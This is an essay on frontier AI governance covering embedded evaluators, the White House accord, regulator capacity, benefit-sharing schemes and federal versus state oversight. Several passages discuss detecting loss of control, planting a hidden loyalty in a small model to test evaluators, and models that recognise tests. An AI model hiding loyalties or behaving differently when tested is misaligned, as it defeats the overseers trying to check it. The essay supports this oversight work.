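The work covers training and internal use, where testers of finished models can't help. But the access is narrower than Altman's promise of "employee level" suggested. Apollo's six-person team, which will stay for four months, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety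 program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The restriction on conversations matters because evaluators may not think to request the most useful fact. An evaluator who could talk freely to several OpenAI teams before the July break-in might have connected the warning signs that the company missed.

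Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which would be awkward for an independent evaluator. METR says it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models.

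### What the accord requires

OpenAI links its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on September 29. It fills a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promise four layers of oversight:

1. Controls that monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep models from hacking into systems.
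2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes them if they don't.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings and makes sure that someone acts on them.

The accord's first layer covers training, whereas many laws apply only from release. Its weakness is in how companies are audited. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and prescribes no testing method. The companies are to work out standards among themselves. Each can therefore choose its own evaluator, decide what the evaluator sees and replace it later. Nobody has promised to publish the results or to stop a training run if the auditor finds a fault.

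Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have brought in outside evaluators, and the December timetable gives each signatory until the end of 2026 to hire an auditor. A signatory could meet that deadline by hiring an accountant to check that it followed its written procedures. Judging whether those procedures would stop a capable model is harder, and the accord doesn't require the auditor to have the expertise to do so.

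Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom governments station inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't dismiss them or decide which employees they may question. A legislature could give AI evaluators similar independence by letting the regulator choose them, funding them through a levy on all frontier developers, and guaranteeing them access to staff and records. Amodei's own proposal of June 2026, as The Decoder describes it, is closer to this. He wants qualified third parties to run mandatory tests for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wants a government agency that can block a model.

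### Can CAISSI keep up?

CAISSI has $10 million a year. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, that pays for 33 people and leaves nothing for computing.

New models arrive quickly. OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 nineteen days later. If five developers each release three frontier models a year, a study the size of METR's for each of the 15 models would take about 8 person-years in total, which CAISSI could manage. But METR studied only one question, and covering all four of Amodei's risks at the same depth would take about 32 person-years, or nearly all of CAISSI's staff. Apollo's project at OpenAI will take two person-years, so 15 projects of that size would take 30.

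These costs are guesses, and later studies should be cheaper because evaluators can reuse their tools. Still, the center is too small to examine every frontier model thoroughly, set standards and watch training as it happens. It could test each release for a few dangerous abilities and leave longer studies to outside evaluators.

Evaluators are as short of time as they are of staff. A cyber test may fit into the 30 days of early access that the June 2 order allows, but work that takes eleven weeks, as METR's did, or four months, as Apollo's did, would not. Evaluators who do such long work have to be inside the company before a release is due.

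### The case for a government developer

Some people will still want the regulator to train frontier models, and they have three good arguments. The first is that the regulator's staff would learn things that developers don't write down, such as how a large training run goes wrong. METR's difficulty with bottlenecks suggests that this experience would help.

Many of the best researchers want to work with the newest methods, so a regulator that only checks other people's work may lose them to companies, which also pay more. Still, AISI, METR and Apollo have hired people good enough to find things that developers missed or didn't publish.

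An agency with its own models could also check a developer's claims without asking for access. If a company said that a dangerous behaviour was unavoidable, the agency could try to train a model without it. But the agency would learn mainly about its own model. Two developers with similar methods can produce models with different faults, and a hidden loyalty in one company's model would not appear in the agency's. The agency would still have to inspect the companies' models.

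A single training run of 10^26 operations would cost a regulator about $140 million before salaries and failed attempts, which is 14 years of CAISI's budget or more than a year of AISI's. The regulator would have to spend that much again on each generation of models, or its experience would soon be out of date.

A regulator that built frontier models would also compete for chips and staff, give thieves another target and, in the gambling argument, add another gamble. Its officials would have to judge their own model, and when they judged a company's model, they might treat the methods they had chosen for their own as the safe ones. This conflict is worse than an ordinary dual mandate, in which an agency promotes products made by the companies it regulates.

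### Smaller experiments and public computing

An overseer can learn much of what it needs to know from small training experiments. To test whether evaluators can detect a secret loyalty, for example, one team trains a small model to favour a particular person, and a second team, which isn't told whom, tries to find out. Because the first team planted the loyalty, it knows whether the second team found it, which evaluators can't know for certain when they examine a developer's model.

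At the same price per operation, a run of 10^22 operations costs about $14,000 and a run of 10^24 about $1.4 million. Training an existing open-weight model further is usually cheaper. But if a small model is too weak to recognize a test, evaluators can't use it to learn how a stronger model would behave when it does recognize one. For that, they need the developer's own checkpoints. METR will have these for the OpenAI run it is studying, so it will be able to compare the model's behaviour at different stages of training.

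Governments can also provide computing power to researchers who work for neither a developer nor a regulator. Britain's public supercomputer Isambard-AI has 5,448 AI chips. At the speed assumed earlier, it could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about five days, but would need nearly 18 months for 10^26. This capacity is more than enough for safety experiments, but too little to train a frontier model even if researchers had the whole machine to themselves. Public computing would let them try to reproduce a developer's published safety results, but would not give them access to an unpublished model or its training records.

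### Matching capacity to the task

The capacity that a regulator needs depends on what it has to decide.

| Oversight task | Capacity needed | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Check a developer's reasoning against its own safety policy | Reading private reports and incident records | Public versions may omit how close a model came to a limit |
| Find out what customers could misuse | Testing through an interface, repeated as the model changes | The developer may have missed or played down a weakness |
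| Decide who may use a model with dangerous skills | Testing with safeguards removed | A refusal doesn't show that the model is unable |
| Detect loss of control, or misuse by the company's leaders, during training and internal use | Working inside the developer, continuously | There may be no finished model to test, and the records are private |
| Confirm that a test would catch a hidden fault | Training experiments on smaller models | Only someone who planted the fault knows the right answer |
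| Learn how an untried method behaves at full scale | Access to a developer's frontier run, with power to stop it | Small experiments may not show it |

A regulator would have to train a frontier model itself only for the last of these tasks, and only if no developer was already training one, since evaluators could otherwise follow the developer's training run from inside. But if no developer was training such a model, the regulator would be creating the danger in order to study it.

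Legal access is the scarcer resource. METR discovered something important about Anthropic with half a person-year of work, but it could do that work only because Anthropic invited it. A developer with more to hide could decline to invite anyone, and a government laboratory could not see inside that company even if it had its own frontier model.

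## Can AI's benefits be spread without spreading control?

Most countries will never inspect a frontier developer, let alone train a frontier model. Plans that concentrate development therefore usually include a promise to share AI's benefits with everyone else. Sharing benefits can mean giving people money, access to AI services, or a say in decisions. Alaskans get a yearly payment from the state's oil fund, but that payment doesn't let them decide where companies drill. Someone who uses a free chatbot has access to AI but earns nothing from it. A say in decisions gives people some control, but a promise to share benefits may not include it.

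A single developer could in principle serve the whole world and pay everyone a dividend. Money and access can therefore spread widely while development stays in a few hands. But this arrangement is harder to sustain if the recipients can't enforce it.

### Can recipients enforce the promise?

Alaska's experience suggests that a right to money can be weak even in a democracy. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the state's annual payment to residents. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, because the legislature has to approve the money each year. The payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Alaskans could at least vote against the politicians responsible, whereas a country that receives payments from a foreign AI project has no such vote.

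Access can disappear faster than money. Anthropic's foreign customers lost Fable 5 within hours in June 2026.

A promise is more secure if whoever makes it needs something in return. AI companies now need customers and workers, and American chip designers need Dutch and Japanese equipment. Some of this leverage may fade. If AI did most paid work, a government could raise its revenue from a few AI companies and would depend less on its citizens' labour. It might then find it easy to break its promises to them.

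Recipients could instead hold a copy of the model's weights, which nobody could withdraw, but that would increase the risks of theft and misuse. Sharing only older models would reduce both risks but would keep the recipients behind.

### Taxes and pledges

A tax on AI profits, paid into a public fund, doesn't change who develops AI or who sets safety rules. It concentrates only the power to collect and spend the money. Its main limit is geography, since the United States can tax OpenAI's profits much more easily than Kenya can. Kenya could tax sales to its own residents, but a developer might then raise its prices or leave.

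A company can also voluntarily promise to share its profits. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, such as profits above 1 percent of the world's economic output. That threshold is now more than $1 trillion a year, several times the largest annual profit any company has ever made. If a company pledged half of its annual profits above $1 trillion and then made $1.5 trillion, it would donate $250 billion.

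Such a pledge costs a company little today because it will probably never earn that much, and it doesn't require a treaty. But the company keeps control of its AI, and unless the pledge specifies the recipients, the company also controls who gets the donations. If the pledge is a binding contract, a court can enforce it, though a company might first move its profits to a business that never signed. A company that earned 1 percent of world output might also have enough political influence to get the law changed.

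### Shares for countries that don't build AGI

Intelsat for AGI, MacAskill's plan for an international project, reserves 10 percent of the project's equity for countries in good standing. It divides half of this equity equally among them and half according to population. If the project distributed a yearly profit of $1 trillion and all 193 members of the United Nations qualified, they would share $100 billion. Each country would get about $259 million from the equal half, plus about $6.10 per resident from the other half.

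| Country | Population | Equal part | Population part | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhutan | 0.8 million | $259 million | $5 million | $264 million | $330 |
| India | 1,450 million | $259 million | $8.8 billion | $9.1 billion | $6.30 |

The formula is generous to small countries, but it would do little to discourage the countries most able to build AGI from building their own. China has almost as many people as India, so it would also receive about 0.9 percent of the profit. It could buy more equity by joining the project, but the reserve alone would give it little reason not to compete.

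The payments are also insecure. In the draft treaty published by Forethought, the members decide by a two-thirds vote whether a country is in good standing. A country that loses this status loses its payments and all AI-related trade, and the draft provides no way to appeal. The list of major decisions does not include whether to pay out profits or reinvest them, so the United States could apparently decide that alone with its 52 percent.

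Countries in good standing could also buy access to some of the project's models over the internet. The project would choose which models to offer, and the draft doesn't limit the price. Only members would gain the right to buy frontier chips, so an outsider that lost access could not easily train a replacement. The project would promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, but outsiders would have no way to enforce this. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only.

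MAGIC would offer its members more, but the proposal is less specific. Hausenloy and colleagues want "equitable" sharing of scientific results and, later, of the income from general-purpose systems, but they give no formula. They also say that joining would let countries influence the direction of AI, but they don't describe how members would vote. Members would have some leverage because they could threaten to leave the moratorium and train their own models, though a country with no chips would gain little from making that threat.

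The MAGIC paper cites TRIPS, a trade agreement on intellectual property, as a precedent, and says it let developing countries obtain medicines invented elsewhere. TRIPS does allow a government to license a factory to make a patented drug without the owner's consent, which works because someone other than the patent holder can make the drug. A country that can only use a model over the internet has nothing to give another company that would let it supply the model, so a guarantee of access is worth much more if a second supplier exists.

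### What Senator Sanders proposed

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give the American public half of every large AI company. In an earlier op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he said the bill was meant to give the public a direct role in deciding AI's future as well as a share of the wealth.

A company would pay the tax once, in newly issued shares. If it had 100 million shares, it would issue another 100 million to a public fund, halving each existing owner's stake. When the company later issued more shares, the fund would get a matching number. A company that underpaid would have to bring the fund's stake up to 60 percent.

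The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centers, AI chips and other hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. The Federal Trade Commission would give them 90 days to separate these businesses from their other businesses. This is a form of structural separation, but it would not divide the layers of AI from one another, so one company could still make chips, train models and sell them to the public.

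The shares carry votes as well as income. The fund would receive half of each class of stock, including any special class that gives founders extra votes. A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and choose its representatives on each company's board. With half the votes, the commission could block any shareholder resolution that needed a majority and could pass one with the help of a single other shareholder, so it would often come close to being able to direct the company.

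The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its representatives could pursue those goals even against the company's financial interests, and nobody could challenge a board's action on the ground that it served those goals. The President would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader for four seats and by the Speaker of the House for three. At most four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, but those four would be a majority, and a party that controlled both chambers would supply every list.

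The income is less certain than the votes. Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. That would take about $350 billion a year. The bill doesn't require the fund to sell shares to raise this money. If it sold none, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in dividends, because the other shareholders would get the same amount as the fund. American shares typically pay only 1 to 2 percent of their value in dividends, and some AI companies still lose money. OpenAI projects a $14 billion loss for the year in its own documents, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

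When asked about this, Sanders replied that Americans could not lose money on shares they had not bought, according to Fortune (2026). That is true of the purchase price, but the payments would shrink if share prices fell. The fund could sell shares to keep paying, but it would lose votes by doing so. Congress would also have to approve the payments each year, as Alaska's legislature does.

The bill has virtually no chance in Congress, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. The Congressional Research Service says in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) that companies or their shareholders might also challenge its constitutionality.

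### Could the fund slow AI down?

Sanders says Americans must be able to slow AI down, but a clause in his bill might prevent that. It bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct. Voting to make all five frontier developers postpone their next training runs by 90 days would probably break this rule. The commission could safely delay only one company at a time, whereas a waiting period set by law would apply to all of them.

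American Action Forum has nearly the opposite worry. It argues that representatives with the same goals would vote alike on every board, and that the ban would be hard to enforce. Five companies with the same half-owner would also be less independent of one another, even if they kept separate staff and chips. The ban might therefore stop an openly announced pause but not quieter coordination.

### Does a government go easy on companies it owns?

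A government that owns shares in a company may hesitate to impose a rule that would lower their value. Even a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). A safety rule that reduced the value of Sanders's fund by a tenth would cost the fund $700 billion and each American about $100 a year. As with dual mandates, voters would notice that loss sooner than an accident the rule had prevented.

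Taxes already create some of this conflict. The federal government takes 21 percent of corporate profits, so it has an interest in AI profits without owning a share. Under Sanders's bill, the government would collect $21 of every $100 in taxable profit and the fund would own half of the remaining $79, bringing the public's interest to about $60. That would give the government a much stronger reason to be lenient than the tax alone does.

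Some evidence from other industries partly supports the objection. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared how public and private organizations complied with American clean air and safe drinking water laws. The public ones broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to penalize them. But many of these organizations belonged to local governments, and their regulators didn't share in any profits. Regulators may have been lenient because public bodies have political allies, or because a fine would fall on taxpayers. A separate safety agency would help, but it would still depend on politicians whose voters received the payments.

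Sanders's bill is meant to counter the profit motive by letting the fund's representatives put public safety first. Reason (2026) objects that this contradicts the bill's purpose, because a company that acts against its financial interests can't be expected to stay profitable. The public might reasonably accept smaller payments in return for fewer accidents, so this isn't a contradiction. But a commission that often chose safety over profit could not also promise everyone $1,000.

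Voluntary stakes might be worse than Sanders's tax in one respect, because the tax would at least treat rivals alike. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April and, according to American Action Forum, might donate shares to start one. In a discussion of *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, speakers at the Council on Foreign Relations considered whether Sam Altman might also want government contracts or the President's friendship. If the government owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, officials would have a reason to favour OpenAI when deciding whose models to approve.

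Most of these problems would be smaller if the fund received income but no votes, and invested that income widely. Norway's fund, which Sanders cites as a model, invests the country's oil money in thousands of companies abroad and may own no more than 10 percent of any listed company. An American fund could gradually swap its AI shares for shares in companies across many industries. A rule that hurt AI companies would then barely affect the payments, though the public would also gain less if AI companies outperformed the rest of the market.

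### State and corporation

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, warned that nationalizing AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. He compared the result to a central bank digital currency, government-issued electronic money that many conservatives fear could be used to monitor people (Nusca, 2026, *David Sacks has concerns about government equity in AI companies*). He thought a "central government AI" would have even more power over information and behaviour.

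His objection is strongest against the fund's votes. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms on mass surveillance because the government didn't control its board. If a public commission had chosen half the directors, they might have supported the refusal, but directors chosen by a commission friendlier to the President might not have. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that once the government owns stakes, the remaining dispute is over who gets to use that power and for what. A future President would inherit the fund's votes through the commissioners he appointed.

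The objection hardly applies to payments that carry no votes, because receiving a dividend doesn't give a government the power to direct a company. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes too far when it counts wealth-sharing partnerships as "soft" nationalization and argues that they too involve government control. But the broad taxes and general rules the institute prefers would avoid the conflict of interest better than a stake in particular companies would.

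One of the two main arguments for public ownership is that AI companies built their models from everyone's books, code and conversations, so the public is owed part of the proceeds. LPE Project, a left-leaning forum on law and political economy, argues that the models would be worthless without this data. The argument supports paying people, but not giving them votes on a company's board. It also supports paying people all over the world, since they wrote that material too, but the bill would pay only Americans.

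The other argument for public ownership is democratic, since Sanders objects to letting a handful of billionaires decide matters that affect everyone. A commission that published its votes would be more accountable than a founder with special shares. But a regulator with limited powers would also be accountable, and would leave the companies more independent of the government. Public ownership makes more sense if legislators can't write adequate rules in advance and need someone in the boardroom to respond as problems arise.

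### Which safety aims depend on sharing benefits?

The instruments differ in what they concentrate and in how recipients could respond to a broken promise.

| Instrument | What recipients get | What it centralizes | What they can do if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax and public fund | Money | Collecting and spending | Citizens can vote; foreigners can't |
| Windfall Clause | Money | Choice of recipients, unless the pledge names them | Sue, if the pledge is a binding contract |
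| Intelsat for AGI reserve | Money and the right to buy some services | Development, and deciding who is in good standing | Nothing in the draft treaty |
| MAGIC | Scientific results, later money, and some influence | Development above a limit | Leave the moratorium, if they can build models |
| Access guarantee | Services | The power to withdraw them | Switch suppliers, if there is another |
| Sanders's fund | Money and votes | Half the votes in every large AI company | Vote for a different Congress or President |

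Sharing benefits does little to prevent theft, misuse or loss of control, because a model is equally dangerous whoever gets the profits. Sharing them can't prevent a seizure of power either, unless recipients also get a say that the people in charge can't take away.

Sharing AI's benefits could help most by giving outsiders a reason not to race. Suppose two countries compete for a prize worth 100. If the winner keeps everything, winning is worth 100 more than losing. If the loser gets 40 and the winner keeps 60, the difference is only 20, so each country has much less reason to take risks to win. If the loser gets 1, roughly what China would get from the Intelsat reserve, the difference is still 98.

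Benefit-sharing works only if the loser of the race to AGI believes the winner will keep paying. The winner must also be able to detect a secret AGI programme and stop the payments, so benefit-sharing depends on inspection. Money won't dissuade a country that is racing because it fears an attack. Such a country would need a veto, or some other protection that the winner could not remove.

Within one country, payments can make people more willing to accept AI and compensate those who lose their jobs. President Trump said of a public partnership with AI companies that Americans are "going to like it better". But such payments could work against safety, because people who receive a yearly cheque from AI companies have a reason to oppose a pause. They would have much less reason if the payments came from a diversified fund or general taxation.

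## Must oversight sit in a single body?

Sharing AI's benefits works only if someone can detect a secret project, and most other parts of a safety regime also depend on inspection. Because one careless developer can be enough to cause a disaster, the rules must bind every developer capable of causing one. It doesn't follow that a single organization must make and enforce those rules or do all the inspecting.

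### Three regulators and a fourth

Suppose three countries each have five capable developers and a regulator that enforces the same minimum standard for protecting model weights as the other two. A thief will look for the least secure of the fifteen developers. That developer is as secure as it would be if a single regulator enforced the standard on all of them. If one country goes beyond the minimum, its developers become safer without making those in other countries less safe.

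Then a fourth country offers to host developers without requiring them to meet any standard. If a company can move there and keep its customers, the thief has an easier target, and the first three regulators may weaken their rules to keep other companies from leaving. Merging the three regulators would stop them from undercutting one another, but the merged regulator would still have no jurisdiction over the fourth country. That country has to adopt the minimum standard, or the other three have to make moving there unprofitable.

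The number of regulators also matters because regulators make mistakes. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of a serious lapse in any year, and a 5 percent chance of wrongly blocking any safe model it reviews. If they err independently, the effect of having more of them depends on whether they divide the companies among themselves or all check every company.

| Arrangement | Chance in a year that a lapse leaves some developer unchecked | Chance of wrongly blocking a safe model |
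|---|---|---|
| One regulator for all | 10% | 5% |
| Three regulators, each with its own developers | 27% | 5% |
| Three regulators that all check every developer, any of which can block a model | 0.1% | 14% |

When regulators divide the companies among themselves, a lapse by one regulator exposes only five companies, but one exposed company may be enough for theft or loss of control. Three regulators that all check every company catch far more faults but also raise more false alarms. Their advantage is smaller than the table suggests, because regulators that rely on the same tests will miss the same faults.

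### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an international regime with many regulators and one minimum standard. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the organization would check that the country's laws met the standard and that the country could enforce them.

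One version would have each country issue three kinds of licence: for large models (those trained with more than 10^24 operations, for example), for the companies that train them, and for data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data center operators could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers who trained frontier models. The two example thresholds are consistent, since 1,000 chips would take about a month to perform 10^24 operations at the speed assumed earlier.

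Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries or to sell them advanced chips. This would make the fourth country in the example a poor place to move. Trager and colleagues also suggest requiring countries to write these trade bans into their own law before they can get a certificate. Governments often leave it to one another to punish a violator, because doing so usually takes political effort. Under this rule, punishment would be automatic unless governments made an effort to prevent it. But the arrangement could break down if a country with a very large market left.

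Aviation already works this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards, and the FAA checks whether other countries' regulators meet them. If a regulator falls short, the FAA can bar that country's airlines from flying to the United States. Trager and colleagues also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' laws against money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. This is good evidence that countries will change their laws to satisfy an international assessor, but weaker evidence that the laws work. Trager and colleagues concede that trends in money laundering are hard to measure.

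The scheme would also protect trade secrets better than international inspection, because the home country's regulator would inspect the companies. But the international organization might then know too little to write good standards. For example, if a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, a compute threshold would be badly out of date, and the company's government might not want to explain why. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a new standard without giving its reasons, though they admit this would persuade fewer people.

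The scheme has two more serious gaps. Trade bans work on developers that want to sell something, but a company that keeps its best model for its own research may export nothing that customs could recognize. Chip controls would affect that company only when it needed more chips. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, which leaves out systems that a government builds for military or intelligence purposes, possibly including a national AGI project.

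Trager and colleagues think a single agency within each country would probably work better than several, partly because a legislature would struggle to write separate standards for every use of AI.

### Europe's division of labour

The EU combines both approaches. Under the AI Act, the European Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules for particular uses, such as AI that screens job applicants. The strictest model rules apply by default to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to examine models, impose fines, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's sale in Europe or have it withdrawn.

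European privacy law shows what can happen when a company's choice of headquarters determines its regulator. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator leads most of the cases against them. In December 2020 it proposed to fine WhatsApp no more than €50 million. Regulators in other countries objected, a joint European board ordered a reassessment in 2021, and the fine rose to €225 million. The board corrected the problem without replacing the national regulators, but the case took nearly three years, during which a frontier AI developer might train several generations of models.

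### Three states, one template

American states have achieved wide coverage without a common regulator. California, New York and Illinois use the same core template for their frontier AI laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and impose their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York adopted these thresholds in an amendment signed in March (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*).

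| Law | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Register; publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Register; publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours; have a yearly independent audit | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for the framework and audit |
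| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors of compliance with state AI law must register; they may also seek state designation | Signed September 9, 2026; registration compulsory from January 1, 2029 |

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three developer laws "essentially a national framework", which is a fair description for models on public sale. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, wherever the developer is based. A company that moved from San Francisco to Texas would still have to comply if it wanted customers in New York. Because all three states regulate the same few companies, each state's regulators can notice what the others miss.

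The RAISE Act doesn't seem to cover an internal model that a company trains and uses only in Texas, because that model isn't developed, deployed or operating in New York. The states' oversight therefore overlaps for public models, but a developer may be able to choose which state, if any, oversees its unreleased ones. This matters because loss of control and seizure of power can begin with unreleased models.

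Illinois requires audits and California regulates auditors, though the two states didn't plan their laws to fit together. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that the California laws don't require any developer to hire an auditor, though an audit can reduce a company's liability. The first Illinois audits are due a year before California's registration requirement begins. Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered California to meet some deadlines about a year earlier. His order also raises the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government would verify.

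These rules rely mostly on disclosure and fines. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the state's maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's penalties are the same. The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of annual revenue, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. None of the three states has a body that approves training runs.

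### The case for a federal authority

The usual complaint about state laws is that they form a patchwork. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's audit laws because they would add to fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing. Different rules also cost more to follow, which favours large companies. But the three developer laws are similar enough that a company can meet all their incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger.

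A better reason for a federal authority is that states can't do some of what oversight requires. Illinois can't negotiate with China, read classified intelligence about a theft of model weights or stop a training run in Texas. Under Trager's proposed certification scheme, the United States would not qualify if only three states oversaw training and developers remained free to train in the other 47. Several state agencies would also have to compete for the same few specialists.

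A bipartisan draft from June 2026 shows what a stronger federal body might look like. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would require audits every six months, allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and give the federal testing center $300 million over three years, a total of ten times its current annual budget. In return, states could not regulate how companies build models for three years, though they could still regulate use. The audit requirements would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

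None of those reasons requires Congress to stop the states from acting. A federal law can set a minimum that states may exceed, which would cover every developer in the country but leave several overseers in place. Or it can set a maximum, which would leave a single overseer, because a developer that satisfied the federal agency would not have to satisfy anyone else. Illinois has chosen a single overseer within its own borders, since its law bars cities and counties from regulating AI.

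### After the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Their Senate total is four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so an override would need at least 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat supported it.

The result probably rules out a federal maximum for now. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects Democratic bills to treat federal rules as a minimum and keep state laws as the standard that companies follow. But Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, said in Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) that the President is unlikely to sign a bill that leaves those laws in place. Another panelist, Evan Swarztrauber, thought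 a compromise might be possible if the federal law overrode only state rules on safety testing.

The administration can still act without Congress. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that the election left in place the executive order against state AI laws and the Justice Department task force that challenges those laws in court. But states may become more active, since Democrats gained six governorships and five attorney general's offices.

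### When the overseer fails

A powerful federal agency might close the gaps between the states, but it would also depend on whoever was President. *AI policy must fail gracefully*, a May 2026 essay in Asterisk, argues that laws are brittle if they need a cooperative executive. AI policy has usually relied on the executive branch for expertise and enforcement. But a new President may have different aims, and President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in his first week. The current administration has also used its powers against critics, including Anthropic. The essay therefore calls for laws that keep working when one institution fails.

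The leading federal bills would give executive officials powers that they could neglect or abuse. Crowell & Moring report that the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's training, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A secretary could leave either power unused out of dislike for regulation, or might use it too readily against a disliked company. Overuse is a real concern after the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline with a private letter. The FRONTIER Act's required finding of imminent risk would at least give a court something to examine.

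Monitoring also gives an agency power before it issues any order. To enforce a compute limit, it has to know who owns the chips, what the chips are running and how to cut them off. Its officials would know which company was about to overtake its rivals, and could leak or trade on that information. Trager and colleagues worry that governments could use an international monitor to obtain other countries' AI secrets, just as some are believed to have used the IAEA to gather secrets.

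A strict ban makes this worse over time, because the agency would have to lower its computing limit as training methods improved. At a limit of 10^24 operations, it would have to monitor sites with 1,000 chips, including those of universities and companies that had never trained a frontier model. One protection is to let one agency hold the monitoring records and require another to approve any shutdown. Neither agency could then misuse the system alone, but both would have to act to stop a dangerous training run.

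### Can anyone restrain it?

Courts are the usual remedy for an unjustified order, but they may take months, as they did in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. They are also much better at restraining an agency than at making it act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. A developer can challenge a halt, but people endangered by its model usually can't force the agency to impose one. Congress could change this by writing a clear duty to act into the statute.

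Legislatures can expose neglect without winning a lawsuit. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, a shorter deadline than New York or Illinois generally allows. They will be able to issue subpoenas from January. In *The Congress that could decide AI*, Wiblin suggests asking executives under oath which models they are training, with how much computing power, and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety tests. He also wants Congress to fund the federal testing center through a spending bill that the President would find hard to veto.

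Congress needs people who can understand the answers. It had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it stopped funding the office in 1995, and the Asterisk essay proposes restoring something like it. The essay also proposes running technical help for state attorneys general from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC is an odd choice if the purpose is independence from the President, since its chairman is also a vice chair of the President's Super Intelligence Force. A legislative office would be safer, although a Congress led by the President's party might make little use of its findings.

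Company employees can alert several overseers at once. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that the essay supports, would protect workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a serious AI danger, even if no law has been broken. A worker who faced retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not decide within 180 days, the worker could go to federal court, so an unfriendly administration could delay the case but not block it. Some people will still stay silent because they could be without a job for those six months.

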